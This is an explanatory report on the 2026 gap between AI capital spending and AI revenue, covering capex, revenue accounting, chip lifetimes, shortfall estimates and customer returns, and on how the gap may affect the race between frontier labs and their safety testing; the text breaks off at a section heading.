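# How the gap between AI revenue and capital spending shapes the race between AI companies

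## What are AI revenue and capital spending, and why might the gap matter to a race?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) pay for computing equipment long before customers pay to use it. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, which for AI are mostly data centres, chips and the networking that links the chips. AI revenue is what people and businesses pay for AI products, such as chatbot subscriptions and tools that write software. In 2026, capex is several times revenue. By July, Wall Street's consensus forecast for the year's AI capex had reached about $730 billion (The Next Web, 2026), while the whole generative AI market was earning close to $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

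Much of this money passes between two groups of firms. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) run data centres on a very large scale, and most of them rent computing power, or "compute", to other companies. Google belongs to both groups. The labs are competing to build agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and eventually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across a wide range of mental work. AI safety researchers follow the finances of this race because money, or a lack of it, may change how fast the labs move and how much care they take.

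### One dollar, from customer to chip maker

Suppose a business pays a frontier lab one dollar to use a model. The lab rents most of the chips that run the model, so part of the dollar goes to a cloud company. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about 48 cents for each dollar earned. The cloud company bought its chips from a designer such as Nvidia and has to recover the price from the rent.

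Each company books what it receives as revenue, so adding their revenues together counts the same dollar more than once. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives the example of a programmer who pays $100 for Cursor, a coding application. Cursor pays about $60 of that to a lab for the use of its model, and the lab pays about $30 to a cloud company. The three revenues add up to $190, although the programmer paid only $100. The correct count includes only what each firm keeps, which is $40 for Cursor, $30 for the lab and $30 for the cloud company.

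Exponential View, a research newsletter, used that method for the market estimate above. Its founder, Azeem Azhar, explained in an interview on excessreturnspod, *Full Transcript*, that his team built financial models of the main labs and cloud businesses to work out how much each passes to its suppliers. The total excludes chip purchases, because the buyer treats chips as a capital asset. But it includes what labs pay cloud companies to train new models, and investors fund some of that training, so the total can still exceed what end customers paid.

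The chip maker can also collect more than all the customers at the top of the chain spend. In *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, the economist Brad DeLong compares the two amounts for the first quarter of 2026. Those customers paid $30 billion, of which application makers kept $2.5 billion, labs $5 billion and data-centre operators $22.5 billion. Nvidia's buyers paid it $81.6 billion, using profits from other businesses, savings and borrowed money, because they expected to earn rent later.

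Some of the money also circulates among the same companies. Fortune (2025) described arrangements in which Nvidia invests in a company such as OpenAI, which buys services from a cloud provider that Nvidia has also invested in, and the cloud provider then buys or leases Nvidia's chips. Anthropic is in a similar position. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its suppliers, investors, competitors and customers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and that would buy a great deal of compute. But shareholders invest because they expect to get more money back, and that money eventually has to come from people who want to use AI.

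### The financial terms in one example

In this invented example, a cloud company pays $600 million for a data centre that should stay useful for six years, and spends $20 million a year running it. A lab agrees to rent the whole site for those six years at $150 million a year, whether or not it uses the capacity. The lab's customers pay it $5 million a month in the first half of year one and $15 million a month in the second half.

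| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure (capex) | Money spent on long-lived assets | $600m, at the start |
| Depreciation | The cost of an asset, spread over its useful life | $100m a year |
| Operating cash flow | Cash from running the business, before investment | $130m a year for the cloud company |
| Free cash flow | Operating cash flow minus capex | Minus $470m in year one, then $130m a year |
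| Compute commitment | A contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years | $900m for the lab |
| Booked revenue | What the company earned over the year | $120m for the lab |
| Annualized revenue (run rate) | Recent revenue extended to twelve months | $180m for the lab at the end of year one |

In year one the cloud company reports a profit of $30 million, because only a sixth of the purchase price counts as an expense that year, but it spends $470 million more cash than it takes in. Amazon's accounts show the same divergence. The Next Web reported that Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, while its free cash flow fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

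The lab's run rate of $180 million covers the rent, but its booked revenue of $120 million does not. Run rate is always higher than booked revenue when a company is growing fast. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, estimates a run rate of $80 billion at the end of October 2026, against booked revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter, or about $68 billion annualized. Comparisons between labs can also mislead because, as You and Bye point out, Anthropic books the full price when a customer buys through a cloud platform, while OpenAI books only its own share.

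The gap between what AI infrastructure costs and what end customers pay for AI can also be measured in two ways. In cash terms, the companies in the example spent $620 million in year one and customers paid $120 million, which leaves a gap of $500 million. In terms of full cost, the year's depreciation and running costs come to $120 million, so there is no shortfall. The cloud company's $30 million profit offsets the lab's $30 million loss. (The lab's other costs, such as salaries, are left out.) If the chips are obsolete after three years instead of six, depreciation doubles and there is a shortfall of $100 million. The full-cost gap therefore depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful, which nobody knows when buying them.

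Capital spending alone is a poor guide to how exposed a lab is. Labs mostly buy reserved chip capacity, networking and storage and leave the buildings to others, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026). The capital spending then appears in the accounts of landlords and suppliers, but the lab still has to pay them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin.

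### Why the spending comes first

A data centre costs far less to run than to build. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI site, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, at $38 billion and the yearly operating cost at $0.9 billion. Builders therefore have to find nearly all the money before the first customer connects. Global Data Center Hub notes that Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and that some of the company's power and facility contracts run for 20 years.

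Forecasting demand that far ahead is hard when revenue compounds monthly. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told an interviewer that small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different outcomes, and that the range becomes "really, really wide" one to two years out, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported. After eighteen months, a lab growing 10% a month is 5.6 times its original size, and one growing 15% a month is 12.4 times. A lab that orders capacity for 15% growth but grows at 10% has more than twice the capacity it can sell.

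Ordering too little computing capacity is also risky. In spring 2026, Anthropic's capacity fell behind demand, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that a shortage could send customers to competitors, while an excess could leave the company unable to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that he responded by planning around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which the company expects to beat about nine times in ten.

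If revenue triples every year and new capacity takes more than a year to arrive, a sensible company will spend more on equipment this year than this year's customers could justify. A company heading for disaster looks much the same at this stage, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the spending is a mistake.

### What a race is, and why it worries safety researchers

Researchers use the term "race dynamics" for the way each lab's speed, spending and caution depend on what its rivals do. Compute makes the race self-reinforcing because, as You and Bye describe it, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. A lab that falls behind one year may therefore find it harder to compete the next.

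The worry about safety comes from a trade-off between testing and speed. Before releasing a model, a lab can check for problems, such as whether the model helps people carry out cyberattacks or deceives its users, and try to fix them. That takes staff, chips and weeks of work. A lab that tests less can release sooner, or use the same people and chips to build its next model. It gets most of the reward for being early, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on everyone else.

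The concern that competition could weaken AI safety predates the present spending. Conn (2017) discussed a principle, published by the Future of Life Institute, that AI teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. A draft paper on competition between states, *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), describes a "race to the bottom" in which actors rush to deploy a risky technology because, if they hold back, a competitor may gain by deploying first. More recently, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn formally modelled the trade-off between speed and safety for competing AI firms. UChicago News summarises their work in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. None of these arguments depends on a gap between revenue and capex, but a gap might change how hard the firms compete.

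### Brake, accelerant or neither

One view is that weak returns slow the race, because whoever covers the difference between what the equipment costs and what customers pay can refuse to keep doing so. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending on AI, found that capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing about 23%. If both trends held, the companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026, and they would have to fund further growth in capital spending from savings, loans or new shares. Epoch offers this as an extrapolation, not a forecast. If returns then disappointed, lenders would charge more, shareholders would object, hyperscalers would postpone orders, and the labs would train their next models later or on fewer chips.

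Funders have so far been willing to finance spending well beyond current revenue, at least for Anthropic. The company announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the plan. Lenders received a claim on future lease payments, and Google and the chip company Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on much of the debt if those payments stopped.

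The opposite view is that weak returns speed up the race. A lab with large fixed obligations cannot escape them by slowing down. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of its compute spending regardless of usage, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. In the S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. EconoTimes puts the amount due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A company in that position might decide that steady improvement is not enough and that it needs a breakthrough, such as agents that take over whole jobs, or AGI. It might also release what it has early.

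The same filing gives reasons for doubt. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) counts $131 billion of cash on hand, so debt is hardly making Anthropic desperate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also sets out a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, though it is unclear how much that duty would matter under pressure. Mowshowitz does find that the business plan centres on a very ambitious bet on "closing the loop", or having AI improve its successors. But the reason he finds in the filing is that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals, not that it has debts to repay.

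A third possibility is that the gap matters less than rivalry itself. A lab with comfortable profits would still fear coming second. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, since a firm that drops out would suffer the catastrophe anyway. Asked why firms would go on, Dziuda answered, "Because other firms are racing." Mowshowitz similarly reads Anthropic's position as being that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

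While money is plentiful, all three accounts predict much the same thing, heavy spending and quick releases, so the boom of 2025 and 2026 alone cannot show which is right. Their predictions differ when returns disappoint. If the gap acts as a brake, companies should cancel orders and slow training. If it acts as an accelerant, companies should take bigger gambles and test less, especially the most indebted ones. If rivalry sets the pace, little should change until a competitor changes course. Different accounts may fit different companies, or the same company at different times. A lab that depends on borrowed money could speed up for as long as lenders are willing and then stop abruptly, while Google, which has a large business outside AI, carried on.

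## How large is the gap?

The brake and accelerant accounts differ in their predictions only when returns are disappointing, so it matters how far AI revenue falls short of equipment costs. Published ratios of capital spending to AI revenue in 2026 range from about 12:1 to less than 4:1, mostly because analysts count different things.

### Capital spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their total for the first nine months at more than $515 billion and their combined plans for the year at $720 to $740 billion. To meet those plans they would have to spend another $205 to $225 billion in the fourth quarter.

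| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Company's plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | +118% | about $220bn |
| Google | $51.4bn | +114% | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | about $45bn | about +30% | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | +80% | $135–145bn |
| Total | over $210bn | +84% | $720–740bn |

(Microsoft's third-quarter figures are what remains after subtracting the other three companies from the total.)

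Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion, and the rest went to Amazon's other businesses, which include retail and delivery. AWS buys ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

The four-company total also leaves out a good deal of AI spending, including that of Oracle, smaller cloud companies, Chinese companies and data-centre landlords. Meta, for example, owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, so its partners bear most of the construction cost. Meta will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that directly estimates AI-related capital spending at about $765 billion for 2026. That is close enough to the four companies' plans to make $730 billion a fair round number for the year.

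### Revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the revenue in frontier AI. Their combined annualized run rate rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026, and You and Bye put it at $105 billion in August. It grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and 3.5 in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's run rate alone was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI told investors that its own was almost $50 billion in September, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. These two figures add up to about $130 billion.

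Anthropic has grown much faster than it planned. Epoch AI cited reports that the company was projecting revenue to grow fourfold or less in 2026, but its run rate rose ninefold in ten months. OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times, and by September it was slightly ahead of that.

Growth has become less even, though. Anthropic booked revenue of roughly $4.6 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Third-quarter revenue was up 1,127% on a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). But it was up 45% on the previous quarter, according to Wheatley's *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (2026), after a rise of about 150% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. In support of that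 view, Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026).

Exponential View has the best available count of revenue for the whole generative AI market. The firm spent six months reviewing disclosures, financial data and cloud purchasing records from more than 1,000 companies. *AI季度收入首超折旧成本，万亿美元算力豪赌步入回报验证期？* (李, 2026) reports that, by this count, customers outside China paid about $110 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, and the run rate had reached $175 billion by then. Revenue was roughly tripling each year, and the later estimate of close to $200 billion fits that trend.

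### Why revenue figures mislead

A run rate can be far higher than a company's actual revenue. OpenAI's run rate was around $21 billion at the end of 2025, if Anthropic's $9 billion is subtracted from the combined figure. Its booked revenue for that year was $13.07 billion, against costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic calculates its run rate by extending 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges to a full year, so one busy four-week period of usage counts about thirteen times.

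Anthropic books sales through cloud platforms gross, recording the cloud provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI books them net. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

OpenAI's annualized revenue seemed to fall from $70 billion to $50 billion in the autumn of 2026 because the two figures counted sales through partners differently. The $70 billion included those sales in full, because investors had wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's revenue from customers had not fallen. With partner sales counted in full, the two labs together were earning about $150 billion a year, compared with $130 billion using OpenAI's lower figure.

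Gross figures are the better guide to the gap because they come closer to what end customers pay. But they include the cloud provider's cut, so also counting that cut in the provider's own AI revenue counts the same money twice, as in Business Engineer's Cursor example.

Analysts also define "AI revenue" very differently. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares several estimates, including Menlo Ventures' count of $37 billion spent on generative AI by US businesses in 2025 and Gartner's forecast of $1.478 trillion in AI spending worldwide for the same year. Gartner's total includes hardware, so much of it is the capital spending that revenue is supposed to repay. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* puts the best-documented revenue at $63.2 billion to $72.5 billion, against planned capital spending that then stood at $690 billion, a ratio of roughly 10 to 1. Tunguz (2026), in *The 12x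 Bet on AI*, reached 12 to 1 in March by counting only what the hyperscalers earned from AI. Dividing $730 billion by Exponential View's $200 billion gives about 3.7 to 1.

Some of the benefit never appears as AI revenue. Meta sells little AI directly but uses it to place advertisements. Longterm Wiki puts the run rate of Meta's AI-enhanced advertising above $60 billion, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much of that advertisers would have spent without AI.

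Reported losses are also a poor measure of the gap. Anthropic's registration statement showed $16.3 billion of revenue and an $80.7 billion net loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz explains that most of the loss arose because Anthropic's shares rose in value, so it had to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares. The company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

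### How much revenue would pay for the equipment?

Comparing a year's capital spending with a year's revenue treats equipment as if it were used up within the year. Wang and Chen give a simple condition that spreads the cost:

AI revenue ≥ capex / L + operating cost + rK

L is the useful life of the equipment in years, so capex divided by L is one year's depreciation. Operating cost covers power, cooling, networking, staff and maintenance. K is the capital invested, and r is the cost of capital, meaning the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. rK is what they could have earned in a year by investing the money elsewhere at similar risk.

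At a required return of 10%, one year's spending of $730 billion requires about $195 billion of revenue a year before operating costs if the equipment lasts six years. Depreciation accounts for $122 billion of that and the return for $73 billion. If the equipment lasts three years, depreciation doubles to $243 billion and the required revenue rises to about $316 billion.

Those amounts apply to the first year, when all the capital is still outstanding. An owner who recovered the same cost and return in equal yearly payments, as with a mortgage, would need less in the first year. The requirement also falls if part of the money goes into buildings, which last longer. Google told investors that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35% went to data centres with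 useful lives of seven to 40 years. The last row of this table applies Google's split to the whole $730 billion and assumes the buildings last 20 years.

| Revenue needed each year, before operating costs | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| All equipment has the same life, first year | $195bn | $316bn |
| All equipment has the same life, equal yearly payments | $168bn | $294bn |
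| 35% goes on buildings that last 20 years, first year | $165bn | $244bn |

Operating costs would add relatively little, about $17 billion at Epoch AI's ratio of running costs to construction costs. A larger omission is that the owners of the equipment don't receive everything customers pay. In DeLong's count, data-centre operators kept only three-quarters of it. If that share held, customers would have to pay a third more than the table shows.

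A run rate of $200 billion also has to cover the chips bought in 2024 and 2025. Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, an investor's map of AI spending, gives hyperscaler AI capex as $235 billion in 2024, $431 billion in 2025 and a planned $775 billion in 2026, which is slightly more than the companies' latest plans. If each year's equipment starts work at the end of the year, the companies would have $1.44 trillion of equipment in use by the start of 2027, measured at its original price. That equipment would need about $370 billion of revenue a year if it lasts six years, or about $590 billion if it lasts three. Both amounts again exclude operating costs.

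The condition covers a single year, so a fast-growing company can fail to meet it early and still recover its money. It is most useful for showing how much growth the owners are counting on.

### How long do chips stay useful?

If the equipment lasts three years instead of six, the yearly requirement for the whole stock rises by more than $200 billion. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2025) argue that AI chips last one to three years, although companies spread their cost over five or six. They argue partly from physical wear, citing an unnamed Google architect who said that chips running at 60 to 70% of capacity, which is normal for AI, survive one to two years, or three at most.

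The rest of the argument is that newer chips could make an old chip too expensive to compete, even if it still works perfectly. Nvidia's GB200, introduced in 2024, runs models four to five times as fast as the H100, which came out two years earlier. Kshirsagar and Chen estimate that producing a token (a short piece of text, the unit in which labs sell use of their models) on a three-year-old H100 costs about five times as much as on a current GB200.

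If they are right, reported profits are too high. In their example, a company spends $100 billion a year on AI infrastructure, half of it on computing hardware. Depreciation on that hardware is $8.3 billion a year if spread over six years and $16.7 billion a year if spread over three. At 2026's level of spending, the same calculation gives a difference of about $61 billion a year across the industry. DSHR's Blog (2025) pointed out that some large buyers had instead lengthened the lives of servers in their accounts, which reduced their depreciation charges.

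One counterargument is that old chips still bring in revenue. Advisor Perspectives (2025) argues that most hyperscalers can protect themselves against obsolescence because so many of their businesses and customers need computing power. If demand for AI disappoints, they can cut capital spending and keep using the chips they have. They can also avoid buying too many chips of one generation.

The economics of running a data centre partly support this reply. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site, which costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, would need to earn about $11 billion in its first year to cover running costs, depreciation over six years and a 10% return. If newer chips then pushed its rent down by 80%, to $2.2 billion a year, the owner would still run the site, because the rent would be more than twice the running cost. But the owner would never recover the construction cost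 at that rent.

A chip can therefore stay in use for six years but lose most of its earning power in the first three. If its rent fell by 30% every year, the owner would collect about three-quarters of the six-year total in the first three years. Standard depreciation spreads the chip's cost evenly over its expected life, so the owner's profits would look too high at first and too low later, even if the chip lasted the full six years as expected.

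How quickly rents fall depends largely on whether computing power is scarce. During a shortage like Anthropic's in spring 2026, customers will rent almost anything that works. Scarce electricity has the opposite effect, because an owner who cannot get more power may replace working chips with new ones that earn more from the same supply. Token prices alone don't show how quickly rents fall. 李 reports that the price of a million tokens fell from about $17 in 2023 to about $2, but part of the fall came from more efficient models, which also let an old chip produce more tokens.

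Kshirsagar and Chen's physical claim relies heavily on one anonymous engineer, so it is weaker than their point about competition from newer chips. That competition matters most for companies that cannot wait out a fall in rents. Advisor Perspectives is much less confident about neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, because they lack other profits and borrow heavily. CoreWeave, for instance, had $16.9 billion of net debt in late 2025 and planned to more than double its capital spending in 2026.

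### Published estimates of the shortfall

The best-known early estimate came from "AI's $600 billion question", published in 2024 by Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm. Sequoia took Nvidia's expected sales of about $150 billion a year, doubled them to cover the cost of the rest of the data centre, and doubled the result to allow the companies using the chips a 50% margin. Longterm Wiki summarises the result as a gap of more than $500 billion between required and actual revenue. Nvidia's data-centre sales have since reached $75.2 billion in a single quarter, as Wang and Chen note, and the same arithmetic would now give $1.2 trillion. But that is the revenue a year's chips must bring in over their whole lives, so comparing it with one year's revenue overstates the gap.

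The consulting firm Bain & Company estimated in September 2025 that AI companies would fall $800 billion short of the revenue they needed in 2030. Kshirsagar and Chen raised the estimate to more than $1.5 trillion by assuming that computing hardware lasts three years. By their account, Bain expected capital spending of $250 to $300 billion and AI revenue of $200 to $300 billion in 2030. Capital spending in 2026 is already more than twice the 2030 forecast, and revenue has almost reached the low end of its forecast four years early.

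The increase from $800 billion to $1.5 trillion is also less well supported than it looks. In Kshirsagar and Chen's estimate, shorter chip lives add only $40 to $50 billion to the capital companies will need each year, for a total of $290 to $350 billion. They then divide this total by a required return of 15 to 20% to get the necessary revenue, about $1.7 to $2.3 trillion. Normally, one would multiply capital by the required return, so a 20% return on $300 billion would be $60 billion. Dividing makes sense only under a different assumption, that companies can afford to spend no more than 15 to 20% of their revenue on equipment. The same division gives a shortfall of roughly $1 trillion or more when applied to Bain's capital spending, even if chip lives don't change.

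Wang and Chen's condition gives a much smaller figure from similar inputs. A hypothetical industry spends $300 billion every year, half on chips that last three years and half on buildings that last 20. Once the oldest assets start to need replacing, it would need about $630 billion of revenue a year, before operating costs, to earn a 17.5% return. That is still two or three times the 2030 revenue forecast in Kshirsagar and Chen's account, but the shortfall would be nearer $400 billion than $1.5 trillion.

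### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

The gap is widening in dollars but narrowing as a ratio. The four companies' capital spending rose from about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $210 billion a year later. If the AI market tripled over the same period, customers' payments rose from about $17 billion a quarter to about $50 billion. Before running costs, the gap grew from roughly $97 billion a quarter to $160 billion, and the four companies' free cash flow has fallen sharply as a result. Capital spending went from nearly seven times revenue to about four times.

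The gap has closed if AI sales are compared only with depreciation. AI sales outside China reached $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with an estimated $21 billion of depreciation on data centres and chips, according to Bloomberg News' *AI sales start to justify data-center spending boom, report says* (2026). (The sales figure is lower than DeLong's $30 billion for the same quarter.) It was the second quarter in a row in which sales were higher. But this comparison ignores operating costs and investors' returns. It is also easier for sales to exceed depreciation during a building boom, because depreciation on equipment starts only when the equipment goes into use. 李 puts depreciation for the whole of 2026 at nearly $111 billion, which is what a six-year life implies for the equipment that Catalyst counts in 2024 and 2025 alone, so most of the depreciation on 2026's purchases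 is still to come.

Once investors' returns are included, whether the gap grows depends on how long the chips last. On Catalyst's figures, if they last six years, the revenue needed to support the whole stock of equipment roughly doubles, from about $174 billion at the start of 2026 to $370 billion at the start of 2027. If actual revenue triples over the same year, from a run rate of about $100 billion to $300 billion, the shortfall stays at about $70 billion and shrinks as a share of the revenue needed. With the same revenue growth but a three-year chip life, the shortfall grows from about $180 billion to about $290 billion.

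Either result depends on revenue continuing to triple. Falling prices need not prevent that. 李 reports that a 10% cut in token prices typically raises token use by 12 to 18%, which leaves revenue 1 to 6% higher. But Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that Anthropic has warned investors its growth may slow sharply. If the market only doubled in 2026, to $200 billion, the shortfall would reach about $170 billion even with chips that lasted six years.

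## Do the businesses that buy AI earn a return?

AI revenue can keep tripling only if businesses keep finding AI worth what they pay for it. People often call the buyers' gain the "return on AI", but they also use that phrase for the profits of labs and data-centre owners, which can move in the opposite direction from the buyers' gain.

### Three returns

A buyer's return is the value of the work that AI adds or saves, minus the price of the AI and the cost of reorganising around it. In a hypothetical example, an insurer pays a lab $1 million a year for a tool that handles claims. The tool saves $1.5 million a year in staff time, but the insurer also spends $800,000 on training and new procedures in the first year. The insurer therefore loses $300,000 that year and gains $500,000 in each later year.

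The lab's return is what remains of the $1 million after paying for compute, staff and research. The data-centre owner's return is the rent it collects from the lab over the life of the site, compared with the cost of building and running it. A good return for one company doesn't guarantee one for the others. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made a small operating profit, while OpenAI lost $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. These results are a poor guide to what the labs' business customers gained, because the two labs sell similar tools to similar businesses and OpenAI also pays to serve hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free.

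In the long run, though, the buyer's gain limits what the lab can charge, because an insurer that stops expecting a gain will eventually cancel. The lab's income in turn limits the rent it can pay.

### The 95% figure

The best-known evidence against buyers earning a return is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report put business investment in generative AI at $30 to $40 billion and stated that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". Kahn (2025) reported in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that the figure drove down the shares of many technology companies that week.

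Between January and June 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, held 52 interviews and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences, according to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide* (2025). The 95% refers only to custom AI tools for specific tasks. Of the organisations studied, 60% had evaluated such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives described its effect on productivity or profit as "marked and sustained".

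Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, pointed out that 80% of the organisations had never run a pilot, so they could not have failed at one. Among those that had, a quarter succeeded. He also noted that the report came from people who were developing or selling the kind of agent technology it recommends. He thinks the 5% probably represents two or three of the 52 organisations interviewed. If three of the 52 succeeded, sampling error alone would allow a true rate between about 1% and 16%. The success rate of a quarter is no more reliable, because it is based on only about ten organisations (20% of 52).

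Paul Roetzer, quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, objected to the NANDA report's narrow definition of success. By his account, the definition also required measurable targets and a return within a set number of months. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton business school professor, called on NANDA to release its full data or retract the report, according to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025).

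However, the report also found that staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, although only 40% of the companies had bought an official chatbot subscription. The report would not have counted any gain from that use. At most, the 95% figure shows that few companies had custom tools in regular use by early 2025, using models that are now long out of date.

### Programmers

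Coding agents have driven much of the labs' recent growth, so buyers' gains should be easiest to find in software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests (proposed code changes) and let developers use as much AI as they liked. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

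Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 46%. Two other methods gave only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% was not statistically significant. They argue that those two methods understate a gain that grows with use.

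Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Over the same period, pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7, so the cost in AI fees of each one rose more than tenfold. (Part of the increase came from a change of tools. The company also paid for Cursor until February 2026, and these figures leave that out.)

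AI was still cheap compared with the people using it. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, the $856 AI fee is less than 6% of that. A 46% increase in useful work would be worth about eight times the fee, and even a 14% increase would be worth more than twice the fee.

Nobody measured how useful the extra work was, but the added pull requests were larger than before and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, but poor design can take years to cause trouble. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case and its gains as closer to an upper bound than an average.

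Writing software faster earns nothing if people never use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

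| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For illustration, let X be the amount of code and H the amount of human review, both starting at 1 and carrying equal weight:

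output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and review stays the same, output rises by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Better models would help most if they also took over the reviewing, as they had begun to do at He and colleagues' company.

Demirer and colleagues also found that developers published more new apps on four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The study does not cover the period after early 2026 or software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where much of the benefit could be. Public coding activity has kept growing. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier, but cannot establish how much usable software those commits produced.

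### Company accounts and surveys

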